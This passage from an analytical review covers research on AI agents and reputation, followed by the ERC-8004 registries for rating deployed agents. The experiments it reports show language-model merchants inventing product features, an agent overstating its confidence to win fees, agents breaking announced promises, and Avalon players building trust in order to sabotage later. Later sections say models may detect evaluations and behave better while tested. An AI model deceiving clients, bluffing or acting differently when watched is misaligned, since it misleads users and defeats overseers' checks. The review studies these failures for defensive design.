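The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is the complaint rate that the platform allows without penalty, about 7.5 per cent in the experiment. The honest merchant in the example does not exceed this rate and loses nothing, while the other is penalised for the 15.5 percentage points above it. In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a strong penalty with no such allowance.

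In the product-choice game, customers saw one outcome at a time, so they had to punish a hard-working firm for bad luck. A platform with many buyers per round can average out most of the luck, so it can forgive some complaints. This also means tolerating a little lying. In the example, a merchant could mislead one buyer in 18 and stay within the band.

The term λr makes the penalty heavier for merchants with better ratings. Yang and colleagues assumed that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when misled, but they did not measure how complaints vary with ratings. They set λ at about 3.6, which makes the penalty for an excess complaint about 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest rating.

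The four models tested were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None was among the strongest models of 2026.

### Telling merchants to be honest

In a separate test, each model had instructions to list only attributes that its product really had. With competitive pressure added, the fabrication rate was still between 63 and 80 per cent. The lies would also have worked on buyers like these models, since each model chose a listing padded with invented features over the honest version at least 80 per cent of the time.

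However, the prompts that added competitive pressure also undercut the instruction to be honest. One gave the model the sole objective of beating its competitors. The other ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily have taken to include the honesty instruction. The result is therefore better evidence of how models handle conflicting instructions than of how they handle an instruction to be honest.

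Yang and colleagues tried five other wordings of the instruction. Only the one that warned of complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty for false claims helped much. Under the pressure to win, it reduced fabrication to 48 per cent of added claims for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the other two models still fabricated more than 70 per cent.

### A penalty with and without a note

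The main experiment had four arms and tested whether merchants would become honest after losing stars. In each of thirty simulated markets, thirty merchants played for six rounds. The researchers prompted merchants to maximise long-run sales. They told them that sales depended on their star rating, but not that false claims would lower it.

| Arm | Do false claims lower the rating? | Note added to the prompt |
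|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | General advice to review how it writes listings |
| C | Yes | The same general advice |
| D | Yes | A statement that its rating and sales fell because of its last change, which it should reverse |

Merchants in arm D got their note only after their rating had fallen. Merchants in arms B and C got theirs in the same rounds as the matching merchant in arm D. Comparing A with B therefore shows the effect of receiving any note, comparing B with C shows the effect of the penalty, and comparing C with D shows the effect of the note's content.

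The general advice changed fabrication by at most 4 percentage points, and adding the penalty barely changed it. The note in arm D had a large effect. In a version that kept the note in the prompt after the first fall, fabrication was 57 points lower than in arm B for Gemma and 62 points lower for Llama, the two models that fabricated most. It was 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. Gemma still fabricated 16 per cent of its added claims and Llama 20 per cent.

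When the note appeared only in the round after a fall, merchants went back to lying once their rating recovered. They needed the reminder even though they could see their own notes from earlier rounds. This pattern resembles the cycles in the models with short memories, but the firms in those models use up their reputation because it is profitable.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, since the same models lied freely when lying carried no penalty. The wording of the note makes this hard to establish, because merchants read that their last change was hurting them and were ordered to undo it. They received this note only when false claims had lowered their rating, so a model that simply obeys notes would have behaved the same way. Sending the same note to merchants whose ratings had not fallen would help distinguish obedience from self-interest.

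Another comparison suggests that ignorance of the rules does not fully explain the merchants' behaviour. Yang and colleagues explained in every prompt that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales. In 27 to 69 per cent of their written reasoning, depending on the model, the merchants then blamed a fall in rating or sales on a claim they had made. This explanation alone would have been enough for a normal type, but fabrication stayed near 50 per cent, compared with 6 to 31 per cent with the note.

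The language models acting as merchants were also poor at calculated dishonesty. The researchers told some of them about the tolerance band and advised them to lie only as much as it allowed. A merchant that calculated perfectly would have misled about 2 per cent of buyers without penalty. The models fabricated 47 to 77 per cent of their added claims, lost their ratings and still misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers.

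### Why an agent would overstate its confidence

The merchants' complaint rate was visible every round. By contrast, *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent whose work the user sees only if she hires it, as in the purchase game.

The game has two rounds, each with a new task. A finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which costs 0.5 and always succeeds, or pay the agent 0.1 to try. The agent succeeds 85 per cent of the time on an easy task and 15 per cent on a hard one, and only the agent observes which kind it faces. Hiring is worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 if the task is easy and 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 if it is hard, compared with 0.5 for doing it herself. She should therefore hire only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent.

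Before the user decides, the agent reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports the truth. A strategic agent, the normal type here, reports whatever earns it the most in fees, which it receives even if it fails. Agents also differ in ability. An able agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20 per cent easy. The user is unsure of both the agent's honesty and its ability.

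Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in either round unless the report makes no difference to the agent's payoff. Suppose she expected even strategic agents to report truthfully. She would take a high report to mean an easy task and hire the agent. Honest and strategic agents both fail at 15 per cent of easy tasks, so she would attribute a failure to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task would then claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without harming its reputation, so her expectation would be wrong. Cripps and colleagues' proof that reputations fade uses the same logic, because a firm that everyone expects to work hard can slack without arousing suspicion.

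How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user trusts it enough to hire it again even after a failure, it claims high confidence on every task. If its reputation is weaker, a failed bluff can cost it the next fee. Let w be the weight the agent puts on the current fee and 1 − w the weight on the next one. When a failure would certainly lose it the next fee, bluffing on a hard task always gains w, but loses 1 − w with probability 0.85. Bluffing is worthwhile if w is greater than 0.85(1 − w), or above about 0.46. A strategic agent with a lower w bluffs on only some hard tasks.

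### What the model reported

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They gave the model its true chance of success in the prompt, so a false report could not be due to ignorance. They also specified that the model was strategic and able, what the user believed about it, and that she updated her beliefs by Bayes' rule. They combined 25 sets of beliefs with four values of w and collected 40 first-round reports for each combination.

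The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98 per cent of easy tasks. It was playing a strategic agent, and the prompt said that such an agent's report need not match the truth, so these results do not show that the model would lie without that permission.

The table compares the agent's rate of bluffing on hard tasks with the equilibrium rate. It leaves out nine of the 25 sets of beliefs, for which no report could affect the agent's payoff.

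| Weight on the current fee (w) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reputation: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Strong reputation: equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weaker reputation: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Weaker reputation: equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

With a weaker reputation, the model bluffed about as often as the theory predicts until w passed the threshold of 0.46. Its bluffing then increased, but by less than predicted. With a strong reputation, it behaved in almost the same way, although the user would have hired it again whatever happened, so it seems to have acted as if its reputation were still at risk.

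The model's forecasts support the same conclusion. In cases where the user was certain to hire it after a high report, it put the chance at 68 per cent on average. With a strong reputation and a hard task, it forecast that it would earn 44 per cent of the next fee, when it was certain to earn all of it. Where its stated payoffs for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher payoff 95 per cent of the time. So the model chose sensibly given its forecasts, but those forecasts were too low, which made it more honest than a normal type would be. The evidence is limited because the model gave its forecasts and its report in a single answer and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

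### What the false reports cost the user

Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who took these false reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. These gains are how much more she would earn with honest agents than by doing every task herself. A user who knew how often strategic agents bluff could recover only 29 per cent of that loss.

To see why knowing the bluffing rate helps so little, suppose both kinds of strategic agent report as the model did. Tasks with a high report then succeed 76 per cent of the time with an able agent and 36 per cent with a less able one, compared with 85 per cent with an honest agent. A user who knew she faced a less able strategic agent would stop hiring it, because 36 per cent is below the 60 per cent she needs. But she would then also do all the easy tasks herself, because she could no longer tell from the reports which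 ones they were.

Arghal and colleagues calculated the 68 per cent loss rather than observing it. They measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents always claim high confidence in the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurs.

They also tested the model on real multiple-choice questions in mathematics, without telling it how likely it was to be right. Asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82 per cent and got 73 per cent of the answers right. In the game, its confidence rose to 86 per cent and its accuracy fell to 67 per cent, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Of the answers it gave with at least 90 per cent confidence, 87 per cent were right when it was asked directly and 74 per cent were right in the game. The incentive to be hired therefore made its confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, even when it had not been told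 its true chance of being right.

### Records compared with contracts

A record also has to affect how others treat its owner. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether language models reward good records in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The table shows the average result across models and games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

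| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| One game, no record | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, who see each other's past play and that of earlier partners | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, who see only each other's past play | 0.32 |
| Same partner each round | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 0.70 |
| A contract that requires payments depending on what each player does | 0.80 |

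Tewolde and colleagues showed that all of these arrangements except the single game can support full cooperation in equilibrium if further rounds are likely enough. In practice, records helped much less than the two forms of commitment, mediators and contracts. Players saw past actions exactly, so noise cannot explain the difference.

Oddly, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history. Giving them extra information about a partner's earlier partners also made cooperation less common, although in theory it should help players distinguish a partner who defected to punish a cheat from one who was just selfish.

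Cooperation based on records also became more common when further rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Part of the reason may be how the agents treated newcomers. If the chance of another round is 70 per cent, about three rounds in ten are first rounds, in which nobody has a history. At 90 per cent, only about one in ten is. Tewolde and colleagues ran this comparison only for the prisoner's dilemma.

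The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash performed best across the benchmark but earned the least when partners changed and players had to rely on records of each other's past behaviour.

### Promises over ten rounds

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how often agents broke their promises. In each round, five agents privately planned an action, took turns announcing one, and then chose what to do. Afterwards, each agent saw everyone's choices and gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games.

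The table covers two of these games, in groups where all five agents used the same model. In the first, diners split a restaurant bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 1.2 to their own share of the bill, so each diner prefers to order it. But each earns 2 if all order the expensive dish and 3 if all order the cheap one. In the second, each agent decides how many of its five tokens to put in a shared pool. Each token in the pool returns 0.3 to every agent, so each agent earns 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything.

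| Game and model | Announcements broken in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average payoff, round 1 | Average payoff, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Bill, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Bill, Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| Pool, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
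| Pool, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Pool, Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 87% | 87% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |

A record of kept promises would have been a poor guide to which agents were good to deal with, because agents that kept more of their promises did not necessarily cooperate more. In the bill game, Claude kept ordering the expensive dish but became more likely to announce it. GPT-5.2 did much the same in the pool game, where it contributed almost nothing by the end and usually said so. Only Claude in the pool game became both more truthful and more generous. Llama broke nearly all its promises in the bill game by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which benefited the others.

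Agents that broke a promise had usually described the deviation beforehand in their private plan. In the bill game, GPT-5.2 announced one dish while planning to order another, and then ordered the other dish, in nearly 97 per cent of cases. But the model wrote the plans on request, and they may not describe what produced its choice.

The first-round lies are weak evidence that the models disregard their reputations, because the prompt for that round did not mention later rounds. A normal type that expected to play only once would have had no reason to protect its reputation.

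An agent that trusts too easily can do badly in a mixed group. In the bill game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. We would expect these payoffs if Llama ordered the cheap dish about half the time and the others always ordered the expensive one. The gap persisted through all ten rounds.

The design of the agents' memory may partly explain this. The prompt included an agent's earlier trust scores when the agent made its private plan, but only the plan and the new announcements when it made its final choice. An agent that had correctly learned to distrust the others could therefore have made that choice without taking its earlier distrust into account.

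### Memory from one game to the next

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five agents, all using GPT-5.1, played fifty games in a row of The Resistance: Avalon. Each player in the game has a secret role, either good or evil. Players choose teams for a series of missions, and an evil player on a team can sabotage its mission. After each game, the agents learned everyone's roles and wrote notes about each other, which they could read in later games.

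Ellawela counted compliments such as "trustworthy" in the notes from the first twenty games. Over the next thirty, the two players with the most compliments served on 150 mission teams, 46 per cent more than the 103 for the two with the fewest. Excluding the teams that players chose for themselves reduces the gap to 38 per cent. The comparison covers only four players, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

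It is also unclear whether the agents should have relied on these notes. Roles were random in every game, so a player's past roles were no evidence of their current one, though past games could still show how each player behaves in each role. The agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil, but by then they already knew his role. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games could be a trap.

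Evil players sometimes let early missions succeed to build trust, then sabotaged later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model had a medium or high allowance for reasoning. With a low allowance, they did it in none of the six games in the same set and in 27 of 76 similar games elsewhere. The samples are small, but they suggest that more reasoning can make an agent better at building a reputation to exploit it, as the borrowers did in the lending game.

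### Departures from the normal type

A normal type also breaks promises in some games and keeps them in others, so the theory is consistent with variation between games, but not with variation between prompts that describe the same payoffs. Arghal and colleagues tested several versions of their prompt, and the rate of bluffing on hard tasks ranged from 56 to 86 per cent. The version with the lowest rate produced the estimate that users would lose 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. The largest estimated loss from any version was 85 per cent.

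The prompt's wording also changed which incentives mattered. When the prompt asked only for a report, the model bluffed 10 percentage points more often at the highest weight on the current fee than at the lowest, and the user's belief in its honesty made almost no difference. When the prompt also asked how likely the user was to hire the model, the weight on the fee made almost no difference, but the model bluffed 41 points more often when the user thought it very likely to be honest than when she thought it very unlikely. Someone who knew only the payoffs could not have predicted either pattern.

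The theorems are hard to apply to language-model agents. The guarantee of a minimum payoff for a patient player assumes that the player will build a good record whenever this is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues' merchants hardly responded when they lost stars without an accompanying note, so the guarantee need not hold for them. The proof that reputations fade assumes that a normal player recognises when a lapse is safe and takes advantage of it. A model that always treats its reputation as fragile may lapse less often, so its reputation could last longer than the theory implies.

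The theory also assumes that players remember the record and draw the right conclusions from it. In these experiments, the researchers decided what each agent could remember and when it could use that memory. More memory did not always help. A lasting note stopped Yang and colleagues' merchants from returning to their old lies, but a longer history made cooperation less common in Tewolde and colleagues' games. A model can also respond differently to its own record than to someone else's.

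The results may also change with newer models. If stronger models respond better to incentives, they may protect their reputations more reliably when doing so benefits them, but they may also get better at recognising when a lapse is safe. There are hints of this in the Avalon games, but none of these studies compares successive generations of one model in the same game.

None of the experiments lasted long enough to show a reputation fading slowly under noise. The longest series was the fifty games of Avalon, whereas the earlier example of slow decay covered about 1,350 periods. Longer experiments should be much easier with language models than with people. Shi and colleagues estimate that their tests cost $1,685 for about 126,000 turns (one agent playing one round is a turn). At that price, following one agent for 1,350 rounds would cost about $18, although later rounds would cost more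 as the record in the prompt grew.

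## Reputation records of deployed AI agents

The agents in these experiments dealt only with each other or with simulated customers. Since January 2026, operators of real agents have been able to list them in public registries where strangers can rate them. The registries follow ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many independent computers. No company runs these registries, so none can expel a cheat as eBay can, and an agent's counterparts have little besides its record to judge it by.

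### How the registries work

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries. An identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. A reputation registry stores ratings. A validation registry stores the results of independent checks, such as repeating a job and comparing the results.

In that draft, an agent that accepted a client's job also authorised the client to leave feedback. The current version drops this rule. According to Singh (2026) in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, any account can now rate any agent it doesn't own or operate. This stops agents from choosing who rates them, but it also lets people rate agents they have never used.

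A rating consists of a number, up to two labels and an optional link to evidence such as a receipt. The registry has no official score. Users can request the average of the ratings they select, or calculate their own scores from the raw data.

### The first three and a half months

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch on 29 January to 13 May 2026. Their data cover 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings.

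| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
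| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum had no link to a description file, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of them. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had valid files, but two templates accounted for 85 per cent of the usable descriptions. Even a listed service may not work. When ASPERN, a commercial tracker, later contacted 2,088 computers that host agents, only 279 replied successfully.

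The ratings are hard to average because reviewers use the number for different things, including marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. If one client gives an agent 95 out of 100 and another enters 1 to confirm that the agent was reachable, the average is 48. Labels do not solve this problem. On Ethereum, 19 ratings labelled "review" ranged from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

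Because the registry accepts almost any number, a single rating can also outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Capping each rating at 100 would not make scores much harder to inflate, because most agents have few ratings. An agent with two ratings that average 86 needs only one perfect rating to get above 90. Xiong and colleagues found that one perfect rating would take the median agent to 90 on all three blockchains, so the last row of the table also shows the typical cost of a high score.

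On Base, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents in total, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Agents can therefore afford fake ratings, but nobody measured how much extra business a better score brings, so it is unclear whether fake ratings are profitable. Most agents receive so little money that there may not yet be much to gain.

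If any agent can buy a perfect rating for a fraction of a cent, good and bad agents are about equally likely to have one, so seeing one should hardly change a client's opinion of the agent.

### Who wrote the ratings

Few ratings came with any evidence. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a particular task. During the study period, 94 per cent of reviewers on Base made no payments of the type used by x402, a common payment system for agents. Some of these reviewers may still have dealt with the agents they rated, because they could have used free services or paid in other ways.

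Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where their accounts got their first funds. A new blockchain account usually needs someone to send it a little currency for transaction fees. The researchers identified the first account to fund each reviewer, then the first account to fund that one, and so on, and flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same account. They ignored funders that were smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that many unrelated people may use.

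This method can flag innocent people. Customers of a currency exchange may all receive their first funds from one of its accounts, and a company may pay the fees of everyone who reviews agents on its site. Tracing funds back through several transfers makes such coincidences more likely. The method can also miss a cheat who funds each account separately through an exchange. Testing it on accounts with known owners would show how often each kind of error occurs.

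In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour also suggests coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. Most of these ratings were a score of 70, and in the busiest 24 hours the accounts posted one every 14 seconds. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of them made no further transactions.

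Coordinated ratings do not always raise an agent's score. For the median agent rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A service that automatically monitors hundreds of agents might produce a similar pattern without any intent to deceive. Even so, clients should treat its ratings as one opinion, however many accounts it uses. ASPERN's later figures suggest that ratings still come from few sources. Of the 911,582 ratings it counted, 34 per cent came from ten addresses, and 92 per cent of rated agents had only one rater.

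Scores can also be compared across blockchains, which does not require identifying coordinated reviewers. If scores measure quality, an agent that scores well on one blockchain should usually score well on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their two scores had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect correlation). However, nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, so there was little variation to compare.

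Scores can also be uninformative when they come from ordinary activity. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social platform that gives each AI agent a karma score, in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026). They had a language model grade three comments by each of 5,000 active agents for qualities such as reasoning and good faith. The grades had almost no correlation with karma (0.02), so popular agents did not write noticeably better comments than unpopular ones. A second language model mostly agreed with the first (0.85), though both could make the same errors. Good comments are only weak evidence that an agent would do good work for a client.

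### Whose record it is

An eBay seller's record usually reflects the conduct of one person or business. An AI agent combines a developer's model with an operator's instructions, a set of tools and often a memory of earlier work. Changing any of these can change how the agent behaves, so it is not obvious what its record should be attached to.

Under Ethereum's current standard, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. Singh warns that an owner can sell an old identity along with its good ratings. In *ERC-8004*, a public discussion thread about the standard, an AI developer pointed out that the identity does not specify which language model the agent uses. An operator can therefore replace the model and keep the ratings.

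People can instead judge an agent by its developer's reputation. A company that replaces its models every few months still keeps its name, and it may have more to lose from a scandal than the operator of one agent. But thousands of operators may use its models for different purposes, so the company's record is weak evidence about any particular agent.

A record for each model version would be more specific and could grow quickly. If a thousand agents used the same model and each finished ten jobs a day, they would need a few hours to produce the roughly 1,450 observations that established a committed firm's reputation in the earlier example. However, the same model can behave differently under different instructions, as it did in Arghal and colleagues' experiment.

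The most relevant record would cover one exact combination of model, instructions and tools, but it would have little time to grow. If an agent completes five rated jobs a day and its operator replaces the model every six months, each version collects about 900 ratings, fewer than the 1,450 in the example. Real records are much shorter. Even on BNB Smart Chain, which had the most ratings per rated agent, the average was about seven.

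When a new version of an agent keeps the old version's record, the record can hide a drop in performance. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 jobs with a success rate of 98 per cent, and its new model fails one job in ten. After 100 more jobs, the overall success rate is still 97.3 per cent. A client who looked only at the last 100 jobs would see 90 per cent.

Starting a new record after every update would avoid this, but would discard useful evidence when the update is minor. Letting the operator decide when to start a new record would not work either, because the operator would keep a good record and call the agent new when its record was bad. This would have the same effect as whitewashing, even if the agent kept its name.

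An update to the AI model makes old ratings less relevant, so to a client it resembles the hidden takeovers that sustain reputations in reputation models with changing types. But the operator chooses when the update happens and keeps the profits afterwards. The operator also loses future business after a lapse, so it is the long-lived player, while the AI model is closer to the technology that a firm uses.

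The sale of an identity is a real takeover, since the new owner may have different interests. The theory requires such changes of owner to be hidden, but ERC-8004 makes them visible on the blockchain. An operator can, however, change the model without announcing it.

Behaviour can also vary without any update. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that books flights to a conference. It might choose a return flight after the last session one time, and the next time choose one that leaves that morning because it is on sale. They conclude that a language model's past results do not guarantee its future ones. A record can still be useful despite this variation, because the reputation models allow for conduct that varies at random, as long as the probabilities are stable. An update can change those probabilities.

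A new tool can change the consequences of an agent's actions even if the model stays the same. If an agent has only drafted emails, even a perfect record is poor evidence of how it will behave once it can send them.

### Records from tests

An operator could test a new version thousands of times before any client uses it, and publish the results as a record. However, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites several recent studies in which leading models could detect evaluations or adapted their behaviour to them. If an agent behaves better in tests than in use, its test record will overstate how well it behaves for clients.

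Test results can be much weaker evidence of reliability when agents recognise tests. Suppose a reliable agent handles 99 per cent of jobs properly. An unreliable one handles 80 per cent properly in ordinary use, but 99 per cent when it recognises a test. If the unreliable agent never recognises tests, 11 passes in a row raise the odds that an agent is reliable tenfold. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, the same increase takes 239 passes, and if it recognises them all, passes provide no evidence of reliability.

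If an agent behaves better whenever it expects someone to check its work, test results may be a poor guide to what it will do unsupervised. So may a long record of good results on closely supervised real jobs. Testers can reduce this problem by making tests look more like ordinary jobs, or by secretly checking a sample of real ones.

### Repairing the ratings

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a scale for each label, use medians instead of averages and limit the influence of each reviewer or funder. They also recommend that reviewers prove they have paid the agent or given it a task. They leave building and testing these changes to later work.

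Requiring proof of payment would make fake ratings more expensive, but a cheat can pay itself from a second account and lose only the fees. If a marketplace kept 5 per cent of each payment, a fake sale of $10 would cost 50 cents, nearly 200 times what a rating costs on Base. The requirement would also prevent honest users of free services from leaving ratings.

The validation registry could help with the problem of changing versions by recording proofs from secure hardware that an agent ran particular software. But according to Singh, its designers have withdrawn it for rework, and it was not part of the official release in September 2026. It would also solve only part of the problem, because an operator that rents a model over the internet could use its own hardware to prove what its own software did, but not which model the developer ran.

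EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes two further draft standards, one for group decisions and one for how agents point to skills, tasks and identities on a blockchain. Neither changes how ERC-8004 handles ratings.

### Separate records and graduated access

Even accurate ratings can mislead a client if they are for a different kind of work than the client needs. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task and giving more weight to recent results and to thoroughly checked ones.

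In one example, a financial program that handles $10 million needs a security audit. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 per cent success rate, but only ten security jobs, which automated scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security jobs, and experts reviewed the security jobs and approved 85 per cent of them. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent, but a separate record for security work favours the second.

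If an agent succeeds in 85 per cent of 30 jobs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 94 per cent. Splitting the record by task and version makes each sample smaller. If an agent's 300 jobs cover five types of work under each of three versions, there is an average of 20 jobs in each category. Even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

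Chishti and colleagues would also give agents with better records more access to data and tools, and demand larger deposits from agents with doubtful records. Access would grow as an agent proved itself on less important jobs, which limits the damage a newcomer can do. But an agent that controls more may also have more to gain from cheating, as the model of Gatta and colleagues shows, so a good record on small jobs should not by itself qualify an agent for much larger ones. The proposal is conceptual, and Chishti and colleagues report no test of it.

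Tomašev and colleagues propose setting an agent's freedom partly by how serious a failure at the task would be, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Deleting a database or making a financial trade would require tighter control than flagging an entry or drafting an email. Clients would then need to rely less on an agent's record when a mistake would do serious harm. The framework is for designers of future systems, who would still have to work out how much control each task needs.

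### Limits on what clients can lose

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) is designed to limit clients' losses even if a cheat can invent any number of reviewers. Links between agents represent trust, and each link has a capacity measured in money. A client can pay an agent only through a chain of links with enough free capacity, and the payment reserves that amount on every link in the chain. The reserved capacity becomes available again if the client is satisfied, but is permanently lost if the client complains.

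Suppose honest agents have two links to a cheat's accounts, each with a capacity of $10. The cheat can create 10,000 more accounts and link them to each other with unlimited capacity. But every payment from an honest agent to any of them has to cross one of the two original links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with the cheat at any time.

An agent can still earn trust and then steal as much as the limit allows. The system also starts with a group of agents that everyone has to assume are honest, so someone has to choose them.

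A malicious client could use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents, but it must first build links to them by paying them and approving their work. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage is at most a fixed multiple of those payments. For example, if chains can have at most four links, each dollar the client pays honest agents lets it destroy at most three dollars of capacity between them.

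Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, and losses stayed within the limit. The transactions were real, but the test does not show how agents would behave if they knew the rules and had money at stake. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which would be too much for very small purchases.

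### Records that forget

Chard and colleagues built Cairn, a working rating service that accounts for changing behaviour by halving each rating's weight every three days. By their formula, an agent with 20 fresh perfect ratings has a score of 0.90. If nobody rates it for 12 days, its score falls to 0.56, close to the 0.5 that an unrated agent gets.

Fading ratings prevent an agent from relying on work that an earlier version did, but they also help agents that cheat. An agent with 20 fresh ratings of zero has a score of 0.10, which rises to 0.44 after 12 days without new ratings. It can therefore lose most of its bad record by waiting, without changing its name. Cairn also reports how much evidence supports a score, and by default it does not recommend agents with so little evidence left, whether their old ratings were good or bad.

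In the purchase game, a firm that nobody trusts cannot produce evidence that it has changed. Chard and colleagues found a related problem in simulations where some agents always gave wrong answers. When the other agents asked at random, the ratings identified the bad agents perfectly. When the others refused to ask anyone with a low score, detection almost completely failed, because the bad agents received no new ratings and their old ones faded. A marketplace whose ratings fade may therefore have to keep giving low-rated agents some harmless work.

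Cairn's ratings of the Moltbook agents came from real comments, but the study did not test whether clients who relied on the ratings got better results. In the simulations, the scores were reliable only while most raters were honest. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, the reviewers that Xiong and colleagues flagged wrote more than 90 per cent of the ratings.
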